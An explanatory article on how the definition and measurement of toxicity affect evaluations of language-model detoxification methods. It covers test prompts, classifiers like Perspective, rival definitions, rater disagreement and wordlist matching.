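# How the definition of toxicity changes test results for methods that suppress toxic text

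## How toxicity reduction in language models is tested

Toxicity reduction, often called detoxification, aims to make language models produce less text that is rude, hateful, threatening or otherwise abusive. A language model is a program that writes by extending a piece of text, and models trained on web pages sometimes extend it with insults or slurs. Researchers have proposed many suppression methods, which change a model's training data, weights, internal activity or choice of words. They judge a method by counting the model's toxic outputs with and without it.

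The number of toxic outputs found in a test depends on what the researcher treats as toxic and on the tool used to count them. Many published tests follow a design that *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) introduced, along with a widely used set of test prompts of the same name.

### How a language model continues a prompt

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step known as sampling. It appends the token to the text and computes new logits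 for the longer text, and so on until it reaches an end marker or a length limit. In the notation of Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of these single steps:

p(s₁, …, s_T) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_T | s₁, …, s_{T−1})

If only three tokens could follow the prompt "The referee was a complete", with logits of 2 for "professional", 1 for "idiot" and 0 for "mystery", softmax would give them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About one continuation in four would contain the insult.

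The tester's sampling settings change these odds, so the same model can appear polite or abusive. Temperature divides the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.1, the three logits become 20, 10 and 0, and "professional" is chosen more than 99.9 percent of the time. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a set threshold, commonly 0.9, and discards the rest. Here "mystery" would drop out and the probability of "idiot" would rise to 0.27.

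A language model learns its word probabilities from its training text, and web text contains abuse. Gehman and colleagues scored two large web collections with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that returns a score between 0 and 1. The service closes at the end of 2026. In the collection OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model, GPT-2, 4.3 percent of documents scored 0.5 or more, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit communities. In an open replica of that collection, 2.1 percent did.

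In a controlled experiment reported in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity score of the outputs (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 31.15 with no 4chan text to 46.08 when 4chan made up a tenth of the training data.

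The prompt also affects whether a model produces toxic text, but even non-toxic prompts can lead to it. For 48 percent of the non-toxic prompts that Gehman and colleagues tried, at least one of GPT-2's 25 continuations was toxic. Some of the innocent-looking prompts that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

### Where suppression methods act

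*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) sorts the methods by mechanism. Most act in one of four places.

- Training data. Developers remove toxic documents before training, or rewrite them. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a language model reword toxic passages while keeping their meaning, then trained other models on the result.
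- Further training. Developers take a finished model and train it some more, either on non-toxic text or on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This changes the model's weights for good.
- Internal activations. These are the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to its logits. Activation steering, as Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GAPS*, takes the average activation on non-toxic examples, subtracts the average on toxic ones, and adds the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, while the model writes.
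- The choice of the next token. The simplest version is a word filter, which sets the logit of any listed word to minus infinity. In the referee example "idiot" falls to zero, and the other two tokens rise to 0.88 and 0.12. Subtler versions use a second model or a classifier to push down tokens that tend to lead to toxic text.

A few methods fall outside this list. Saglam and Kalogerias adjust the numerical encoding of the prompt without changing the model, and guardrails screen prompts and finished answers without changing what the model would have written. Methods can also interact. Li and colleagues deliberately added 4chan text to the training data, expecting that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity would be easier to steer away from it, and their tests supported this.

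### The standard test

The test begins with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from an open replica of GPT-2's training data, about 8 million English documents that Reddit users had linked to. They cut the documents into sentences, dropped those shorter than 64 characters or longer than 1,024, and scored the rest for toxicity with Perspective. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so to include enough of them, the team drew 25,000 sentences from each of four score ranges: 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75, and 0.75 to 1. They then split each sentence in half, using the first half as the prompt and the second as a human-written continuation for comparison, and scored each half separately with Perspective.

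The finished set has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones. Half of the full sentences were chosen to be toxic, but only 22 percent of the prompts are toxic because the toxicity is usually in one half of the sentence. Since toxic sentences were deliberately oversampled, a toxicity rate on these prompts does not estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter toxic text.

Few later studies use the whole set of prompts. Saglam and Kalogerias used 1,199 prompts from a subset labelled "challenging", reasoning that base toxicity on the rest is already low. For 64 percent of those prompts, at least one of three continuations from unmodified GPT-2 Large was toxic, which leaves plenty of room for a method to show an effect. They also chose models without safety training because these produce toxic text more readily. Such results are weak evidence of how often a commercial chat assistant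 produces abusive text.

Testers sample several continuations of each prompt, because a model may write something harmless on one draw and an insult on the next. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens each, at temperature 1 with nucleus sampling at 0.9. Fereidouni and colleagues drew 10. Saglam and Kalogerias drew three at temperature 0.1, where repeated draws differ little.

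A measure then labels every continuation as toxic or non-toxic. The original test uses Perspective with a threshold of 0.5. The tester summarizes the labels in one or two figures, such as the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, then repeats the run with the suppression method on. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88 percent of the toxic prompts without suppression and for 81 percent with a word filter.

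The comparison is fair only if the settings stay the same, and even in the original study they were not quite the same. For PPLM, a slow method that uses a classifier to adjust activations, Gehman and colleagues generated only 10 continuations per prompt, fewer than for the other methods. A smaller sample gives a model fewer chances to produce toxic text, which may explain part of PPLM's good results.

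The last step is to check that the model still writes usable text, since a model that produced only commas would have a toxicity rate of zero. The usual check is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text; lower values mean more predictable text. Gehman and colleagues measured the perplexity of each modified model on a fixed body of web text to look for damage to the model. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.04, and the modified versions they checked had perplexities between 18.13 and 19.00. Saglam and Kalogerias instead tested the fluency of the output, using a larger model to measure the perplexity of the continuations.

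Perplexity can mislead too, because repetitive text is predictable and so can score well. In the tests by Shao and colleagues, one earlier method lowered GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.53 to 11.30 but reduced the variety of its word pairs by about a quarter. Scores also depend on which model computes the perplexity. When Saglam and Kalogerias scored each model with a larger one from the same family, Llama 3.1-8B came out as more fluent than Qwen3-4B (3.54 against 4.28). When they scored all the text with a single Qwen model, the order reversed (4.46 against 4.09). Many studies therefore add a test of general knowledge, and some vary the strength of the method to measure how much capability is lost with each further drop in toxicity.

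### Concept, written definition and measure

In a test of toxicity reduction, the word "toxicity" can refer to three things. The concept is the broad idea people have in mind, though they disagree about whether it includes swearing, sarcasm or harsh criticism. The written definition is the sentence or policy that specifies what counts as toxic in the test. The measure is the instrument that applies the definition to text: a word list, a classifier, a language model acting as judge, or a group of human raters.

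The distinction comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy or ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, brought it to the evaluation of generative AI, using the example of text that demeans social groups. They first pick the groups and a general definition. They then tie the definition to things an observer can count, such as sentences that equate a group with an animal or a disease. Finally, they choose who or what will do the counting, and they write the instructions. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) recommends the same order, so that the explicit definition can guide the instructions for a judge model.

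People can dispute a toxicity score because they define toxicity differently or because the classifier measures it badly. If a model writes "this damn printer is broken again", a tester who counts all profanity as toxic will disagree with one who counts only attacks on people, and no improvement in the classifier will settle their disagreement. Early versions of Perspective, by contrast, gave high scores to the sentence "I am a gay man", which is not toxic under any reasonable definition, so those scores were measurement errors.

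The standard test uses Perspective's written definition of toxicity, "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment; likely to make people leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that this wording requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, while the people who labelled the training data were told that either one was enough. The published definition and the reported score therefore describe slightly different properties.

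### Where a definition enters the test

A definition of toxicity affects how outputs are scored, but it has usually already influenced the choice of prompts and the design of the suppression method. Four studies show how these choices combine.

| Study | Choosing prompts | Building the method | Scoring outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | Perspective scores | Depends on the method: Perspective scores, a public list of offensive words, or a classifier trained on Jigsaw data | Perspective |
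| Saglam and Kalogerias | "Challenging" part of RealToxicityPrompts, plus two other sets | The Perspective score itself, which the method tries to lower | Perspective, then a second check with the open-source classifier Detoxify |
| Shao and colleagues | ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups | A hate-speech data set, plus Detoxify scores to choose among rewritten texts | Detoxify |
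| Fereidouni and colleagues | RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic and non-toxic example texts | A classifier built on the language model RoBERTa |

The choice of prompts is the easiest way to overlook how a definition of toxicity affects a test, because most researchers download the prompts ready-made. RealToxicityPrompts sorts its prompts using Perspective's toxicity scores from 2020, so veiled hostility that Perspective missed is in the low-scoring ranges. Researchers who report results separately for "toxic" and "non-toxic" prompts keep that sorting, even if they score the outputs with a different measure.

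A method for suppressing toxic text may have no written definition of toxicity. A word filter defines it by a list of words, and a steering vector by the two sets of examples averaged to compute it. Shao and colleagues define toxicity broadly, to cover any rude or disrespectful speech likely to drive someone out of a conversation, but their data for training and rewriting consist of hateful statements about social groups. An insult to one person fits their definition but is not what the data mainly cover.

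Some studies also use the same classifier both to reduce toxicity and to measure it. Shao and colleagues use Detoxify to pick the rewritten training texts and to grade the models trained on them. Saglam and Kalogerias's method stops processing a prompt once the Perspective score falls below 0.5, the threshold their test uses to count a continuation as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular because a test that uses the same classifier misses the errors the classifier made while shaping the model.

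A second toxicity measure is useful only to the extent that it differs from the first. Saglam and Kalogerias rescored their outputs with Detoxify, and their method still did better than its main rival at similar fluency. But Detoxify was trained on data published by Jigsaw, so the second test used a different classifier with largely the same definition of toxicity. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) goes further by scoring continuations of 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts prompts with both a RoBERTa-based classifier and a general language model. However, those prompts were originally sorted using Perspective.

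## Writing down what counts as toxic

Tests of toxicity reduction usually use a definition that Jigsaw wrote for online comment sections. Other teams have written definitions that are narrower or that divide toxicity into different categories, so the same output can be toxic under one definition and harmless under another.

### Jigsaw's definition

Jigsaw sets two conditions, that a comment is rude or disrespectful and that it is likely to make people leave, and a comment can meet one without the other. "Only a fool would miss tonight's match, see you all at eight" is a little rude, but it will not make people leave a chat group. A polite and very gory account of an operation might well make people leave a cooking forum. Neither comment is toxic under the public wording, which requires both conditions, but both are toxic under the "either" rule that Perspective's raters followed.

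The "either" rule always produces at least as many toxic labels as the "both" rule, and it may produce many more. Suppose that 20 of 100 comments are rude, 15 are likely to drive people away, and 10 are both. The public wording, which uses the "both" rule, gives 10 toxic comments, and the raters' "either" rule gives 20 + 15 − 10 = 25. The real gap is probably smaller, since raters who find a comment rude tend to assume it will drive people away.

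The wording has also changed as researchers reused it. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google and Jigsaw, uses the public "both" wording to describe its rating task. *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments* (Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2021 competition on finding toxic passages asked only whether a comment was "somewhat likely" to make a user leave or give up on sharing a view. Two studies that cite Jigsaw's definition may therefore have given their raters different instructions.

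The claim that toxicity drives people away is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made users spend less time there. On Facebook and Twitter, hostility towards an opposing group was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets, and toxic Twitter conversations grew larger and deeper reply trees than civil ones. The last two findings are correlations, and a heated topic could attract both abuse and replies. None of the three shows that the people under attack stayed, since a site's total activity can rise while the targets leave. But together they make it hard to believe that toxicity has a single effect on "people" in general, which is what raters have to predict.

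The condition is even odder for language models, because a model's continuation of a sentence from the web isn't part of any discussion, so the rater has to imagine one. A rater who imagines a gaming chat would judge the text differently from one who imagines a bereavement forum.

### Toxicity and its neighbours

Jigsaw also defines several narrower categories, which Goyal and colleagues list. They overlap with toxicity without matching it.

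- Profanity is a matter of vocabulary. "This bloody weather" is profane and attacks nobody.
- An insult needs a target but no swear word, as in "You've never had an original thought in your life."
- A threat expresses an intention to hurt someone, and it can be perfectly courteous.
- An identity attack is a negative or hateful comment aimed at someone because of their identity. It is the nearest of Jigsaw's categories to hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity.

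Unsafe advice falls outside all of these. If a chatbot politely tells a patient to double a dangerous dose, its answer will pass a toxicity test because nothing in it is rude. Toxicity results are therefore poor evidence about safety in general. Hartmann and colleagues found studies of hate speech or language model safety that reported Perspective's general toxicity score without mentioning that it measures something different. They also fault Jigsaw for never explaining how its narrower categories relate to toxicity or whether the list is complete.

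Researchers do not agree on which of these terms is the broadest. Among the 23 papers that Pachinger and colleagues compared in 2023, one treats toxic speech as a kind of offensive speech, and another does the reverse. A German competition counted sarcasm, shouting in capital letters and accusations of lying as toxic. Readers can therefore learn little from the word "toxicity" in a paper's title until they find the written definition.

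### Narrower and differently divided definitions

PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025*, a competition to rewrite toxic sentences politely in 15 languages, covers only explicit toxicity. A sentence qualifies if it contains obviously obscene or rude words and still has some neutral content. Sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hatred of a group with no neutral content do not count, because a program cannot politely rewrite a sentence that expresses only contempt. One of the organizers' model answers turns a vulgar phrase into "what a bad excuse for a reason". This is still disrespectful, and a rater using Jigsaw's definition could reasonably call it toxic.

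Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, took almost the opposite approach. They wanted to clean a collection of training text, mostly old books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries. Their scheme scores text from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: bias about race or origin, about gender or sexuality, about religion, and about ability, plus violence and abuse.

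- 0: the text may mention a stereotype or an act of violence, but objectively.
- 1: it implies a biased belief or a suggestion of violence.
- 2: it states a biased belief clearly, without much aggression.
- 3: it promotes hatred or the superiority of one group, calls for violence, or makes a persuasive case for a stereotype.

Raters disregarded slurs and offensive words because the team wanted to detect bias without overreacting to vocabulary. In one collection of old newspapers, for example, a word that is now a common insult for women always referred to dogs or other animals. The drawback is that a plain insult to one person scores 0 on all five parts.

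A third approach relies on intent. *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2025) counts a comment as toxic if it is an insult or incites hatred or violence, and an insult must recognizably aim to disparage someone or something. The dataset records vulgar language separately, so a comment can be vulgar without being toxic. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues) is much broader. Its 44,000 comments are labeled for hostility and insults but also for sarcasm, condescension, dismissiveness and unfair generalization, much of which PAN leaves out.

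Pachinger and colleagues (2025) relabelled 1,983 Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw's raters had already labelled, and the two sets of labels broadly agreed. The largest conflict concerned 155 comments that Jigsaw's raters had labelled toxic but the new raters considered neither toxic nor vulgar. The team reread 50 of them. Only eight were toxic under a broader definition than the team's, for example because they accused someone of lying. Another 14 seemed plainly non-toxic, which suggests a mistake in Jigsaw's labels, and 26 depended on slang, missing context or a judgment that could go either way. In this sample, the definition mattered less than error and interpretation, but the sample was not typical because the team had left out comments with several labels or more severe ones.

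### Seven difficult cases

Definitions that agree on obvious abuse can label unusual cases differently. Reading each definition literally gives the following labels for seven invented texts. "Open" means the definition's wording does not determine a label.

| Text | Jigsaw, both conditions | Jigsaw, either condition | PAN | Arnett and colleagues | Pachinger and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
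| Friendly swearing: "Holy crap, that was a good talk." | Not toxic | Open | Toxic | 0 | Not toxic, but vulgar |
| Polite demeaning claim: "With respect, women are not suited to running companies." | Probably toxic | Toxic | Not toxic | 2 for gender | Open |
| Quoted insult: "He called the referee an idiot and got a red card." | Not toxic | Not toxic | Toxic | 0 | Not toxic |
| Counterspeech: "Stop calling immigrants lazy. That's a stupid thing to say." | Open | Toxic | Toxic | 0 | Open |
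| Reclaimed term: a gay man warmly greets his friends with a former slur | Open | Open | Toxic | 0 | Not toxic |
| Neutral identity statement: "I'm a Muslim and I work as a nurse." | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | 0 | Not toxic |
| Harmless continuation: "his keys, so we drove back", after the prompt "My idiot brother forgot" | Not toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic | 0 | Not toxic |

Four of the seven are toxic under PAN's definition. Arnett and colleagues' scheme gives only one a score above 0, the polite claim about women, which PAN's definition excludes. A filter that removed the rude words would cut the toxic count from four to zero under PAN's definition but leave it at one under Arnett and colleagues' scheme.

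Friendly swearing is toxic under PAN's definition because it contains a rude word and the rest of the text is neutral. It is not toxic under Jigsaw's public wording, since nobody would leave the discussion over it, but a rater who finds all swearing rude could label it toxic under the "either" rule. Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) argue in *Something Just Like TRuST* that a compliment with a swear word in it need not be toxic, yet their instructions to raters list profanity as a form of abusive language. Under another of their rules, raters should choose a non-toxic reading if one comes easily, so the compliment would not be labelled toxic.

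The quoted insult is hard to classify because none of these definitions mentions quotation. The writer reports rudeness without being rude, so the comment isn't toxic under Jigsaw's definition, but PAN's criterion covers only rude words and neutral content. Raters also have difficulty with quotations. Pachinger and colleagues examined 60 comments on which their raters had split three to two, and found toxic quotations in five.

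Counterspeech, which answers and opposes hateful remarks, can be rude. In the example, "stupid" describes a remark, not the person who made it. Twelve of the same 60 split comments targeted something other than a person, and readers tend to find such attacks milder. The example is easy to classify under Arnett and colleagues' scheme because it mentions a stereotype only to reject it.

Whether a reclaimed term is toxic depends on who is speaking. Atil and colleagues tell their raters that they will have no information about the speaker or the audience, and Perspective also receives only the text. Of these cases, only the neutral identity statement is indisputably non-toxic from its wording alone.

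All five columns give the same label in the last row, but only if the evaluator scores the continuation alone. With the prompt included, the text calls someone an idiot and would be toxic under most of the definitions. Scoring the continuation alone can also miss toxicity, since "I completely agree" is harmless by itself but not after a demeaning prompt. Raters in *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations* judged a higher proportion of texts toxic when they could see the context. Jigsaw reports that context can make a text seem more or less toxic. *Full Instructions*, a set of guidelines for rating chatbot conversations, handles this by having raters judge a reply's stance as well as its offensiveness. A written definition for continuations needs to specify which text the rater is judging.

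### How people label whole texts

A labelling project starts with instructions, normally a definition with examples and rules for difficult cases. Many teams then select or train their raters. Goyal and colleagues had a contractor test candidates on 50 questions, with explanations after wrong answers, and required at least 75 percent correct. Atil and colleagues put six students through three rounds of training. These steps reduce careless labelling, but they also remove or retrain people who sincerely read the definition differently, so they account for part of the raters' later agreement.

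The amount of human labeling varies widely. Jigsaw collected ten judgments on whether each of 100,000 Wikipedia comments contained a personal attack. In its Civil Comments dataset, three to ten people usually rated each of about two million news comments, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. Arnett and colleagues had people label only 15 passages, used those labels to refine a prompt, and had a language model label two million more.

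Small panels of raters give unstable labels for borderline texts. Suppose that 40 percent of all raters would call a comment toxic. In a random panel of five, a majority would still call it toxic 32 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a panel of 15. Adding raters makes the label more stable but doesn't reduce the underlying disagreement about the comment.

The answer options given to raters differ too. Atil and colleagues offer only toxic and non-toxic. Goyal and colleagues use a four-point scale: very toxic (−2), toxic (−1), unsure (0) and not toxic (1). An "unsure" option saves raters from guessing, but researchers then have to decide how to count unsure votes.

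That decision is made in the last step, which combines the votes. Suppose five people rate a comment on Goyal and colleagues' scale, and one votes "very toxic", one "toxic", one "unsure" and two "not toxic".

- Goyal and colleagues call a comment toxic if its mean score is below 0. The mean here is (−2 − 1 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 5 = −0.2, so the comment is toxic.
- Under a majority vote it is not toxic, because only two of the five raters said that it was.
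- A soft label keeps the share of toxic votes, here 0.4. Civil Comments uses this kind of label, as Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus* explains.
- Pachinger and colleagues would discard the comment, because they drop those with two toxic votes and two or three non-toxic ones.

Under a single definition of toxicity, the same five opinions have produced four different results, depending on how they were combined. Papers that report only "human labels" omit the method of combining them, which can determine whether borderline text counts as toxic.

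Researchers often summarize agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observe with the disagreement they would expect if people voted at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb asks for at least 0.667. Toxicity labels usually fall short of this. Atil and colleagues reached 0.56, and the 2025 relabelling of Wikipedia comments reached 0.57. The relabelling team then dropped the most disputed comments, and alpha rose to 0.64 because the difficult texts were gone, not because the raters had become more consistent.

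The amount of disagreement also depends on how it is counted. In a survey reported in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), 85 percent of comments produced some disagreement. That standard is easy to meet, since a single dissenting answer is enough, and the questions included whether people would be comfortable seeing the comment on any platform.

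### Who the raters are

Some disagreement is related to the raters' identities and beliefs. More conservative raters, and those who score highly on a scale of racist beliefs, are less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Pachinger and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Davani and colleagues that links judgments of offensiveness to moral values, geography and culture.

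Goyal and colleagues ran the largest direct test covered here of whether raters' identity affects their ratings. They formed three groups of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control group of people who were neither. Each group rated the same 25,500 news comments, giving five ratings per comment. Two-thirds of the comments came from samples that mentioned African American or LGBTQ people.

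The groups' ratings were close on average. The control group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ group, so if the LGBTQ group called 20 percent of comments toxic, the control group would call about 19.3 percent toxic. The difference between the control group and the African American group was not statistically significant. The gap was widest for threats, where the control group's odds were 0.714 times those of the African American group. If the African American group labeled 2 percent of comments as threats, the control group would label about 1.4 percent.

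On about 12 percent of comments, the mean toxicity rating of the African American or LGBTQ group differed from the control group's by at least one point on the four-point scale. Of these comments, 71 percent mentioned identities, compared with about 49 percent of those on which the groups' means were equal. The differences ran in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the overall averages. With five raters per group for each comment, chance would produce some gaps of this size, so the 12 percent figure overstates the effect of the raters' identity.

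This suggests that the choice of raters will often make little difference to an overall toxicity rate. It matters much more when outputs are about social groups or written in dialects that some raters misread. Raters' beliefs may matter more than the groups they belong to, but few labelling projects record those beliefs.

### One label or many

There is a good case for settling on one label. An evaluator who compares two suppression methods has to hold both to the same rule, and the comparison is meaningless if the rule changes with the rater. Researchers call instructions prescriptive if raters must apply a fixed rule and descriptive if raters give their own views. Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, relabelled two data sets with prescriptive instructions, and people and language models then agreed more closely than in the original, descriptive versions. Some disagreement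 is also error, as Pachinger and colleagues found when they reviewed 60 comments on which raters had split. Seven were clearly insults or incitement, and four were clearly not toxic. However, high agreement shows only that raters can follow a rule, which may still be a bad one.

One argument for keeping raters' disagreement in the labels is that a majority vote can hide an improvement. Suppose a model produces ten outputs, and four raters in ten find each of them toxic. A majority vote labels all ten non-toxic. If a suppression method replaced them with text nobody objects to, the majority labels would show no change, but the average soft label (the share of raters who find an output toxic) would fall from 0.4 to 0. If the four raters belong to the group that the outputs demean, the majority vote also discards the judgments of the people with the most at stake. Hartmann and colleagues want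 toxicity scores to reflect how far people agree, and they want developers to document disagreement by rater identity and target group.

Evaluators can meet much of both demands by keeping the written definition fixed and publishing every rating. Goyal and colleagues released all 382,500 of their ratings, so anyone can recompute the labels under another rule or for one group of raters. The published ratings still leave out the views of people who weren't recruited, and raters from a narrow group can all agree and still be wrong.

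### Suppression fitted to individual users

A more radical answer to disagreement is to give each user a different standard. Trache (2026), in *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tried this with PRISM, a data set in which people rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Trache inferred each person's sensitivity to six Perspective categories, such as insult, threat and profanity, from the answers they disliked:

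sensitivity = sum of (dislike × category score) / sum of dislike, where dislike = 1 − rating / 100

For example, if a user gave 20 to an answer with an insult score of 0.30 and 90 to an answer with an insult score of 0.05, the dislike weights are 0.8 and 0.1. The user's sensitivity to insults is then (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05) / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.27. Trache then ranked users within each category and assigned each user to the category in which they ranked highest.

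The suppression method runs the same model under three prompts: an ordinary one, one that asks for respectful language, and one that describes a hostile assistant. The last two are specific to the user's category. At every token, the method subtracts the hostile logits from the respectful ones, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength, and adds the result to the ordinary logits. This requires no retraining, so the same model can serve users with different sensitivities.

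Trache's toxicity-distance is the average gap, over the six categories, between the Perspective scores of the model's answer and those of an answer accepted in PRISM. It is not a toxicity rate, so an answer can count as worse even if its toxicity scores are lower than the accepted answer's. At the highest strength, 2.2, the method reduced this distance by an average of 12.65 percent, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 70.60 to 70.22 percent. At the lowest strength, the distance grew by 8.65 percent. The gaps can also be so small that few readers would notice a large percentage improvement. In one example, the distance fell 78 percent, from 0.015 to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1.

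The profiles are also unreliable, because users may dislike an answer for being wrong or dull, and the formula still counts their low rating as sensitivity to whatever Perspective detected in it. Trache compared the personalized method with an unsteered model, not with steering that treats all users alike, so the personal profiles may contribute little to the gain. A stronger test would show users answers steered for their own profile and for someone else's, without revealing which is which, and ask which they find less offensive.

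## Labelling by wordlist

The simplest way to apply a definition of toxicity is to list the words that count as toxic and have a program label an output toxic if it contains at least one of them. This takes no judgment once the list exists, but the number of outputs labelled toxic still depends on what the program accepts as a match.

### Matching words in text

Most programs first normalize the text, at least by converting it to lower case so that "IDIOT" matches "idiot". Some also try to catch disguised spellings, for example by reading "1" as "i". These rules can produce false matches. A program that collapses repeated letters so that "idiooot" matches "idiot" must do the same to its wordlist, which turns the entry "ass" into the common word "as".

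The program also needs a rule for where a word starts and ends. Here are three common rules applied to the entry "ass".

| Text | Whole word | Start of a word | Anywhere in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You ass!" | Match | Match | Match |
| "What a pair of asses" | No match | Match | Match |
| "I assume so" | No match | Match | Match |
| "A dark passage" | No match | No match | Match |
| "You a$$!" | No match | No match | No match |

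Whole-word matching is the usual choice for English. It avoids most accidental matches, but the list must include every plural and verb form. Other languages need different rules. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) used whole-word matching in English, Spanish and German. It added stem matching for Russian and Ukrainian, where words take many endings, and conjugation rules for French verbs. Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so it searched for each entry anywhere in the text.

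Phrases on a wordlist are also hard to match. A program that checks one word at a time can't find "piece of crap", and one that searches for the exact phrase misses "piece of utter crap".

A filter that bans words while a model is writing has to work with tokens, and many words are made of two or more. Gehman and colleagues converted each banned word into its sequence of tokens and blocked whichever token would complete the sequence. Suppose a tokenizer splits "numpty" into "num", "pt" and "y". Once the model has written "num" and "pt", the filter blocks "y". But if the vocabulary also contains "nump" and "ty", the model can write the same word with those two tokens, and the filter will not block it.

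The filter can also block harmless words. If "ass" is a single token and the model would normally write "assassin" as "ass" plus "assin", the filter blocks the word at its first token, although a whole-word search would not have flagged it. Tokenizers also commonly encode a word differently at the start of a text, after a space or with a capital letter, so the filter needs a token sequence for each version. An evaluator should therefore search the finished text for banned words, even if a filter was meant to block them all.

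### Where the lists come from

Many researchers use Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock-photo company made to keep words out of its automatic search suggestions. The company chose entries by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question covers much more than abuse, so the list includes "sex" and "porn". Shutterstock acknowledges that the choice is subjective and varies between cultures. Gehman and colleagues used this list for their word filter.

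The original is no longer maintained, according to a successor, *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*. The successor merges many lists from around the web and contains more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. Its compiler says native speakers still need to review the words.

Other lists were designed to cover abusive language. HurtLex is based on an Italian collection of hurtful words and comes in a "conservative" version and a larger "inclusive" one. The lexicon by Wiegand and colleagues has a base version and an expanded one.

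Researchers can also learn a list from labelled data. Schouten, Barbarestani and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection*, used comments in which people had marked the toxic passages, and gave every word a score:

score of a word = times it appears inside a marked passage / times it appears anywhere

A word enters the list if its score passes a threshold and it appears often enough for the score to mean something. With invented counts, the calculation looks like this:

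| Word | Inside marked passages | Anywhere | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 36 | 40 | 0.90 |
| stupid | 35 | 50 | 0.70 |
| people | 27 | 900 | 0.03 |
| pillock | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and a minimum of three appearances, the list would contain "idiot" and "stupid". Raising the threshold to 0.8 would remove "stupid". "Pillock" has the highest score, but the list would exclude it at either threshold because it appears only once.

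If the data has labels only for whole comments, a researcher can score each word by the fraction of comments containing it that are toxic. Ordinary words then score much higher than they would with marked passages. If half of the comments are toxic, "people" would score around 0.5, so the threshold has to be higher too. A learned list also reflects the slang of the site it came from, and lists that Schouten and colleagues built from one source matched far fewer of the marked words in another.

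The largest multilingual collection here comes from TextDetox, the research project behind PAN's rewriting competition. It has about 176,000 entries in 15 languages, but Lai-Lopez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, counted 140,517 for Russian and 133 for Hindi. El Attar and colleagues explain that the project mostly gathered lists that online communities already maintained, wrote new ones for Amharic and Arabic, and filled out the Tatar list with translations from Russian. Because the sizes reflect what material was available, finding more toxic outputs in Russian than in Hindi with these lists would be weak evidence that the model behaves differently in the two languages.

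### What a list gets right and wrong

A wordlist gives the same labels every time if the evaluator keeps the same version of the list and the same matching code. Running it on millions of outputs takes very little compute. Anyone can read the list and see exactly why a text was flagged, which is impossible with a score from a commercial classifier. An evaluator can also archive the list, while tests that rely on Perspective will be impossible to repeat once the service closes.

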